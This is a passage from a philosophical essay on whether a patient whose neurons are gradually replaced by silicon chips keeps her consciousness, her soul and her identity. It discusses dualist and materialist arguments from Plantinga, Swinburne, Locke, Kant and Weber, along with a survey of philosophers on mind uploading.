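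Schneider could say that a patient with one chip is much closer to an ordinary person than to a silicon one, and that we may therefore trust her. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that this would help only if the loss were sure to come early and to be of a kind that introspection would catch. They also think that going slowly may make things worse, since it is often easier to slide into an error than to jump into one. This seems right, because how much of the brain is silicon matters less than whether the living part receives any sign that something has changed, and with good chips it receives none.

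Schneider has another test, developed with Edwin Turner, that is meant to rule out answers learned from people. They would keep an artificial intelligence away from what humans have written about consciousness and then see whether it could make sense of ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies. If it grasped them easily, that would suggest it knew about consciousness from its own experience. Vera's silicon brain could never qualify for this test, because it copies the brain of someone who has talked about headaches since childhood. Udell and Schwitzgebel doubt the test even for isolated machines, because anyone who worries that a machine could imitate the signs of consciousness should worry that the same machinery could produce these answers too.

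### What a report could show

Udell and Schwitzgebel don't discuss interactionists who think that souls form their own beliefs about experience, but these dualists do have a reason to use the chip test. They needn't accept Udell and Schwitzgebel's account of queries. They can hold that Vera's soul would notice directly if it couldn't see, whatever signals the chip sends to the rest of her brain, and could then use her living speech areas to say so. Brain injuries make this view of the soul doubtful, but anyone who holds it should expect Vera to protest if chips can't support sight. If she looks at the apple and calmly says "I see red", they have some evidence that chips can.

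Suppose that before the operation she gives these probabilities:

- 0.4 that Vera will see as before
- 0.2 that her sight will go without her realising
- 0.1 that she will know it has gone and be unable to say so
- 0.3 that she will know it has gone and say so.

Vera says "I see red", which rules out the last possibility. The probabilities of the others must now sum to 1, so the chance that Vera sees as before rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. But she is still twice as likely to see as before as to be mistaken, and hearing the same words from a hundred more patients would not change this ratio. A doubter who never expected a protest, because she thinks that beliefs depend on the brain, would learn nothing even from the first patient.

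Chalmers says there is no point in actually switching between a neural circuit and its silicon copy, because we already know he would report that his experience stayed the same. He also says the result would be hard to dispute seriously as evidence. But he seems to overlook that if he would give the same report whether or not his experience had changed, the report can't be evidence that it hadn't. His case has to rest on the implausibility of being so badly wrong about his own experience, and he can argue that without doing the experiment.

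It would be much more interesting if Vera protested that everything had gone dark. The surgeon would first suspect a faulty chip, so she would check whether it was sending the rest of the brain what the old visual cortex would have sent. If it was, Vera's speech areas would be receiving their usual signals but producing an unusual sentence. The surgeon could then switch between the chip and the living cortex in a random order that she kept from Vera, and ask each time whether the apple had disappeared. If Vera kept saying yes with the chip and no with the cortex, functionalists would have no good explanation. Interactionists would have one, and so might anyone who thought the chip was affecting the brain in some physical way that the surgeon had failed to measure.

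A surgeon who hopes to learn anything from Vera should therefore replace her speech areas last, so that her soul can still report a loss if it is able to. The surgeon could first replace the areas for sight, hearing, smell and pain, one at a time. Each time Vera reported no loss, an interactionist would have a little more reason to think that a soul can work through chips. But these tests would detect only losses that leave someone behind to report them. If souls leave all at once, as a dualist who thinks they have no parts may expect, Vera could pass every test and her soul could still leave when the next chip is installed.

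## Would it be the same person?

Suppose the surgeon has installed the last chip and the silicon brain has a soul. Anyone who thinks that Vera is a soul will still want to know whether this soul is Vera. Functional sufficiency, Cutter's conjecture that a human-like organization is enough for a soul, doesn't settle this, because it implies only that the brain has a soul, not which one.

If the surgeon scanned Vera's brain and built two silicon copies, each in its own body, functional sufficiency would imply that both copies have souls. Both would seem to remember Vera's childhood and would claim to be her. But if one stubbed a toe, the other would feel nothing, so they would presumably have different souls, and at least one of those souls wouldn't be Vera's. Functional organization therefore can't be all that determines which soul a body has.

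After the operation, Vera's soul may remain, another may take its place, or her body may have none. Someone who gives the silicon brain a 25 percent chance of having a soul has estimated only the combined chance of the first two outcomes. If they think there is a 90 percent chance that any such soul would be Vera's, the chance that Vera herself wakes up is 22.5 percent. If they think there is a 50 percent chance, it is 12.5 percent.

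The method of surgery seems to matter. If functional sufficiency is true and the surgeon replaces one neuron at a time, the brain has a soul at every stage, so a new soul would have to push out the one already there. Dualists don't usually think this happens to people whose brains are working normally. But if the surgeon takes out the whole brain and puts in a silicon one a minute later, a new soul wouldn't have to push out another. The silicon brain is a bit like an embryo, because it has only just met a condition for having a soul. Most dualists think an embryo gets a new soul, not one that has recently left somebody else. A dualist could answer that a brain full of Vera's memories would suit Vera's soul better than a stranger's. But the two copies would suit her soul equally well, and they can't both have it.

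### Reading the comics without a body

Dualists can't simply take it for granted that replacement ends a person, because some of them argue for dualism by claiming that a person could survive it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in *Against Materialism*, imagines that he is reading the comic page of a newspaper when new parts replace every part of his body within a microsecond, and God annihilates the old ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

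1. I could go on existing, and reading, throughout this replacement.
2. My body could not survive it.
3. So I could exist at a time when my body does not.
4. My body could not exist at a time when my body does not.
5. If I were my body, whatever was possible for me would be possible for my body.
6. So I am not my body.

Plantinga argues in the same way that he isn't his brain. Suppose that only one hemisphere works at a time, and that at midnight the working hemisphere transfers all its information to the dormant one and goes dormant itself. Just before midnight, a new hemisphere in the same functional state replaces the dormant one. After the transfer, another new hemisphere replaces the one that has just gone dormant. Both hemispheres are now new, but Plantinga holds that he would still exist, reading the comics as before.

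Our bodies survive the replacement of their matter all the time, so Step 2 may look wrong. Plantinga answers that a body can survive slow replacement but not very fast replacement, because "speed kills". A new cell doesn't become part of a body the moment it arrives, any more than a goldfish becomes part of you the moment you swallow it. The cell first has to exchange signals with its neighbours, take nourishment from the blood and cooperate with other cells, and Plantinga calls the time this takes the assimilation time. If the whole replacement takes less time than that, there is a moment when he has no body, because all the old cells have gone and none of the new ones yet belongs to a body.

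Plantinga replies that he could be conscious then because the new neurons could already be doing whatever neurons do to support consciousness, even though they aren't yet part of a body. This should surprise a hylomorphist who thinks that a chip can't do any of Vera's seeing because it isn't part of her. If Plantinga is right, something that isn't part of a person could support her experience, so a chip might help Vera to feel a headache without ever being part of her.

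### What a materialist can say

Van Inwagen (2007), in *Plantinga's Replacement Argument*, takes materialism to be the view that a person is a wholly material substance, which persists through changes in its properties. This substance may be a living organism or a part of one, such as a brain. He rules out the view that a person is an event. An event might survive very fast replacement of its parts, as a battle can continue while fresh troops replace every soldier, but van Inwagen's materialist can't claim that a person survives in this way.

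The theory of organisms in his earlier book *Material Beings* suggests a different reply. On this theory, as Dew quotes it, an organism exists exactly when and where the event that is its life is going on. A life usually continues while new particles gradually replace old ones, but a materialist who accepts this theory can say that a life would not continue if all the particles changed in a microsecond. If Plantinga is an organism, he would then stop existing, and someone else would finish the comics. So this materialist rejects step 1.

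Plantinga objects to tying a person so closely to a life. He could have died under a truck at six months old, but he thinks the event that is his life, which has lasted more than seventy years, could not have lasted only six months, just as the American Civil War could not have lasted ten minutes. This objection doesn't seem strong. When someone dies young, people say her life was cut short, which suggests that the same life could have been longer or shorter.

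In *Rapid cell replacement*, the mathematician and philosopher Alexander Pruss (2017) tried to improve the argument by replacing cells one at a time, but he concluded that this version fails. It assumes that one new cell makes no difference to a person with billions of them, however quickly it arrives, so the person should survive billions of replacements in a fraction of a second. But if new cells need time to join the body, the body has fewer and fewer cells as the replacement goes on, until it has too few for one more loss to be harmless. (A newly fertilised egg has only one cell, so replacing that cell would plainly kill it.) Pruss thinks a materialist can make a similar reply to the story about hemispheres. A new hemisphere would need at least a quarter of a nanosecond to join the brain, because no influence can cross it faster than light, and if the surgeon replaced the other half before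 then, the patient would not survive.

Plantinga's first step depends on an intuition about what is possible, and a materialist need not share it. Plantinga admits that people can confuse seeing that something is possible with failing to see that it is impossible. Even if his argument succeeds, a materialist might accept that she isn't her body without believing in souls. According to the blog of the Evangelical Philosophical Society (EPS, 2012), Michael Tooley replied that personal identity doesn't follow the identity of the body or brain, and that materialists needn't say it does.

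### Alexandra's two hemispheres

Swinburne's argument on Oxford University Press's blog starts from the fact that patients keep much the same memories and character whichever hemisphere surgeons remove. He expects that surgeons will one day be able to connect a hemisphere to someone else's brain. Suppose they remove both hemispheres from Alexandra, Alex and Sandra, and put Alexandra's left hemisphere in Alex's head and her right hemisphere in Sandra's. Two people would wake up claiming to be Alexandra, and their claims would be equally good.

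Swinburne says that everything we could discover about the person with Alex's body, including her memories and character, is compatible both with her being Alexandra and with her not being Alexandra. Since we already know about all her material parts, he again infers that a soul must determine whether she is Alexandra.

The inference assumes that there is a hidden truth about who she is. Nathaniel Brown's master's thesis, *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (2024), defends the closest continuer theory, which doesn't need one. On this theory, a later person is you if she is the one most closely linked to you and the link is close enough. Alexandra has two equally close continuers, so neither is the closest, and it seems to follow that neither is Alexandra. Awkwardly, though, the theory implies that if the surgeons had accidentally destroyed the right hemisphere, the person with Alex's body would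 have been Alexandra, even though that person would have been no different. This breaks the rule in Tollefsen's argument about brain death that whether *a* and *b* are the same thing depends only on *a* and *b*. A soul theory can keep the rule, because Alexandra's soul is either in Alex's body or it isn't, whatever happens to Sandra.

Brown also thinks that substance dualists can accept mind uploading, the transfer of a person to a computer, only by making implausible assumptions about how souls move from one object to another. That worry is reasonable when the computer is separate from the person's body, but it applies less to Vera, whose soul would only have to stay with the body she already has.

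### Can these dualists expect Vera to be gone?

A dualist who accepts Plantinga's argument can consistently predict that Vera's soul would leave. Plantinga describes only what could happen, and his new cells are "of the same kind" as the old ones. A law of nature might separate souls from silicon.

But the dualist can't easily say that nobody could possibly survive such an operation. If Vera could exist for a moment with no body at all, neurons can't be essential to her. The dualist can say that the surgery would in fact separate Vera from her body, and if Vera is a soul, she might survive that.

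A chip exchanges signals with its neighbours but takes no nourishment from the blood, so by Plantinga's description of assimilation it might never become part of Vera's brain, however long the surgeon waited. If it never did, even a slow replacement would destroy her brain. A dualist could then use Plantinga's argument to conclude that Vera is not her brain, since she could survive the surgery and her brain could not. But the argument assumes that Vera could survive with chips, so a dualist who thinks that chips never become part of a person can't use it while also claiming that she couldn't survive.

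Swinburne's argument is even harder to reconcile with a confident prediction that the soul would be lost. He says that our soul normally goes where our brain goes, but that under abnormal conditions, such as when surgeons divide a brain, "it is unknowable where our soul goes". Replacing a brain with silicon is surely abnormal, so someone who agrees with him should say they don't know where Vera's soul would go. His argument also requires that the facts about a person's matter don't settle who she is. If so, the loss of Vera's neurons can't by itself show that she is gone.

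Swinburne's example of replacing a brain a tenth at a time over ten years suggests the same thing. He says the patient could survive, partly because each new piece has become integrated into the brain before the next operation. From this he concludes that a person can continue to exist without any continuity of brain, memory or character. A dualist who believes this could still think that souls need living tissue, but she would have to get that idea from somewhere else, such as hylomorphism.

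### Souls exchanged in the night

If a person is a soul and souls can't be observed, one soul might replace another without anybody noticing. John Locke raised this difficulty in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (book II, chapter 27). He thought a person's consciousness probably belongs to a single immaterial substance, but he couldn't see anything in the nature of such substances that guaranteed it. If a new soul had replaced Vera's last night and received all her memories, it would believe it had lived her childhood. Locke could only appeal to the goodness of God, who he thought would not let one soul suffer for what another had done.

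In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant compared souls to a row of elastic balls. When one ball strikes the next head-on, it can pass on its whole motion. He suggested that one soul might likewise pass its whole state, including its awareness of everything it had done, to a second soul, which might pass it all to a third. The last soul in the row would remember the experiences of all the others as its own. Kant was attacking philosophers who inferred that they had, or were, a lasting soul from their awareness of being the same over time.

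Dew, who also believes in souls, finds a similar problem in Swinburne's theory. Swinburne thinks a person could lose all her memories, all her traits and all the matter of her body and still be the same person. So two women, Daphne and Velma, could exchange all of these but keep their own souls. Each would then be certain that she was the other. Dew doesn't think this refutes Swinburne, but he finds it troubling that we could be so wrong about who we are.

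The woman in the recovery room therefore can't tell from her memories whether she is Vera. But even on the morning of the operation, Vera couldn't have told whether she had the same soul as the day before.

Locke avoided much of the difficulty by denying that a person is a soul. He thought a person goes wherever her consciousness goes, even if it passes from one immaterial substance to another. A dualist who agrees can say that it wouldn't matter if a new soul arrived during Vera's surgery. As long as the new soul was conscious of Vera's past as its own, she would have survived, somewhat as she could survive with a different heart. Kant, by contrast, concluded that the last soul in his row would not have been the same person all along, even though it would think so.

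Locke's answer is attractive if the surgeon makes only one silicon brain, but if she makes two, both have Vera's memories, and they can't both be Vera. Locke's followers need an extra rule for such cases, and it will probably break the rule about *a* and *b*. Someone who thinks that she simply is her soul can't use Locke's answer. She can say instead that although souls could be exchanged, nobody has any reason to believe that this happens, and it is simpler to suppose that each of us has one soul for life. That seems reasonable, but it is also a reason to expect Vera to have the same soul after a gradual replacement, unless something about silicon in particular would make her soul leave.

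### The brain Vera had last year

Vera's brain has already replaced most of its matter, probably several times. Most of her neurons date from childhood, but they continually replace their molecules. If new matter can separate a soul from a body, how does a dualist know that Vera still has the soul she was born with? Her memories can't show this, for the reason Locke and Kant gave, and her present headache shows only that some soul is there now.

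Suppose a dualist thought that each year of ordinary change carried a 1 percent chance of ending the union of her soul and body and bringing in a new soul. After forty years, the chance that she still had her original soul would be 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. If she looked at a photograph of herself as a child, she would have to accept a one in three chance that it showed somebody else. Hardly any dualist believes this, so nearly all must think the risk from ordinary change is close to zero. They need to explain why the risk from silicon would be higher.

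One explanation is that ordinary change replaces matter with matter of the same kind. But it isn't obvious why sameness of kind should matter. In *You could be immaterial (or not)*, Bailey (2023) imagines an amoeba called Anima whose atoms God replaces one by one, over many months, with angels. Each angel pushes and pulls exactly as the old atom would have, so Anima looks and moves as before. Bailey argues that she survives, even though all her smallest parts end up immaterial. He is opposing philosophers on both sides who assume that a material thing must always be material. If Anima can survive this, replacement with silicon seems a modest change. However, Bailey assumes that anything that takes over a part's causal role becomes a part, which a hylomorphist would deny. J. P. Moreland has replied that the final creature is plainly not the one God started with.

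Another explanation is that the body takes in ordinary matter by its own living processes, whereas a surgeon puts in the chips. Dew doubts that this matters, because only the way the new material arrives is different, and the organism then incorporates it in the same way. That is a good reply about the donated brain tissue in Swinburne's example, but it works less well for chips, at least if hylomorphists are right that souls need living parts. Dew also mentions the materialist Lynne Rudder Baker, who thought that if nonorganic parts slowly replaced someone's organs until metabolism stopped, the organism would no longer exist, but the person would survive as long as her higher brain function and sense of herself continued without interruption. Someone who thinks that people are souls could agree that the person might outlast the organism in this way.

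A third explanation is that ordinary change is slow. This may be true, but a dualist can't use it to object to Vera's surgery if the surgery is just as slow.

### A thousand days or an instant

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber argues that the speed of replacement matters. He thinks it reasonable to believe that a person could survive if chips gradually replaced her neurons, but not if they replaced all of them at once or if someone scanned her brain, destroyed it and built a copy. Eric Olson had doubted whether anybody thought that gradual uploading was possible but all-at-once uploading was not.

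Weber is replying to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who think a person survives either all of these procedures or none of them. They imagine a range of operations, from replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which takes about 1,000 days, to replacing the whole brain in an instant. They find it implausible that survival stops at some particular speed, or that it gradually diminishes as the speed increases. They make a similar argument about distance to connect instant replacement with scanning and copying. Even a chip that replaces a neuron in place sits a few microns from where the neuron was, and they don't see why a few light years should be different in principle.

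Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary things. You still have the same car if a garage replaces its parts as they wear out, but you have a new car if the mechanics throw away every part overnight and build the same model out of new ones. He thinks the difference is whether a thing's later states result from its own earlier states, which philosophers call immanent causation. When replacement is slow, mostly old parts produce the next state, and new parts become old parts once they have settled in.

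He illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part changes in each unit, then after ten units 97 of the 100 parts count as old. If five change in each unit, the number is 85. If ten change, it is 70, even though none of the original parts is left. If we extend the example to 50 parts per unit, the replacement finishes after two units, when no new part yet counts as old, so the number is zero.

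That last case is the kind Plantinga needs, where the replacement takes less time than assimilation. Weber and Plantinga both think a body can survive a slow change of parts but not a sudden one. Weber also assumes, as many philosophers do, that a person can't outlast whatever physical thing supports her mental life, so he concludes that instant replacement would kill her, while Plantinga thinks she could survive and go on reading.

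They may also disagree about chips. Weber says that a chip becomes one of the brain's old parts by playing an active role in how the brain works. Vera's chips would soon pass that test, but they wouldn't qualify if a part also had to receive nourishment. Weber also assumes that functionally equivalent chips would support Vera's mental life throughout, and he notes that people who think consciousness is biological would disagree.

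If Vera is a soul, Weber's argument doesn't explain what her survival consists in, because a soul doesn't survive by having its parts replaced slowly. But the argument does help with where her soul is likely to be. In the slow operation, a single brain exists throughout, and there would have to be some reason for a soul joined to it at the start to leave. In the sudden operation, the brain her soul was joined to is gone. This supports the earlier suggestion that a sudden replacement would create a vacancy, which a new soul might fill.

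Some dualists can avoid this conclusion. Pruss notes that they can say a part belongs to a body because of its relation to the soul, rather than because it has had time to interact with the other parts. A soul might then take in a whole new brain at once, so the speed of the operation wouldn't matter. But nobody could tell whether the soul had taken in the new brain.

Weber accepts that if speed matters, there must be either a precise point at which Vera stops surviving or a range of speeds at which it is indeterminate whether she survives. He replies that we already have to say this about cars and trees, though he admits it is much harder to believe about ourselves. Believers in indivisible souls will choose a precise point, as many of them already do for birth and death. Weber would choose the gradual operation, and a dualist who thinks a soul can accompany a silicon brain has good reason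 to do the same.

### What philosophers think

The 2020 survey that asked professional philosophers about dualism also asked about "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)", with "survival" and "death" as the two main answers. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 54 percent accepted or leaned towards death and 27.5 percent towards survival, while 18 percent gave some other answer. The result was much closer for a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, with 40 percent for death and 35 percent for survival, so some philosophers may think that a digital brain threatens survival more than new matter does.

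We can't tell from these figures how many philosophers think that Vera would have been replaced by someone else, because some might have chosen "death" on the grounds that nobody would be conscious afterwards. But only 27 percent of those who answered another question in the survey rejected the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, so many of those who chose "death" were probably worried about identity. Respondents also weren't told how quickly the emulation would replace the brain, which anyone who agreed with Weber would have needed to know before answering.
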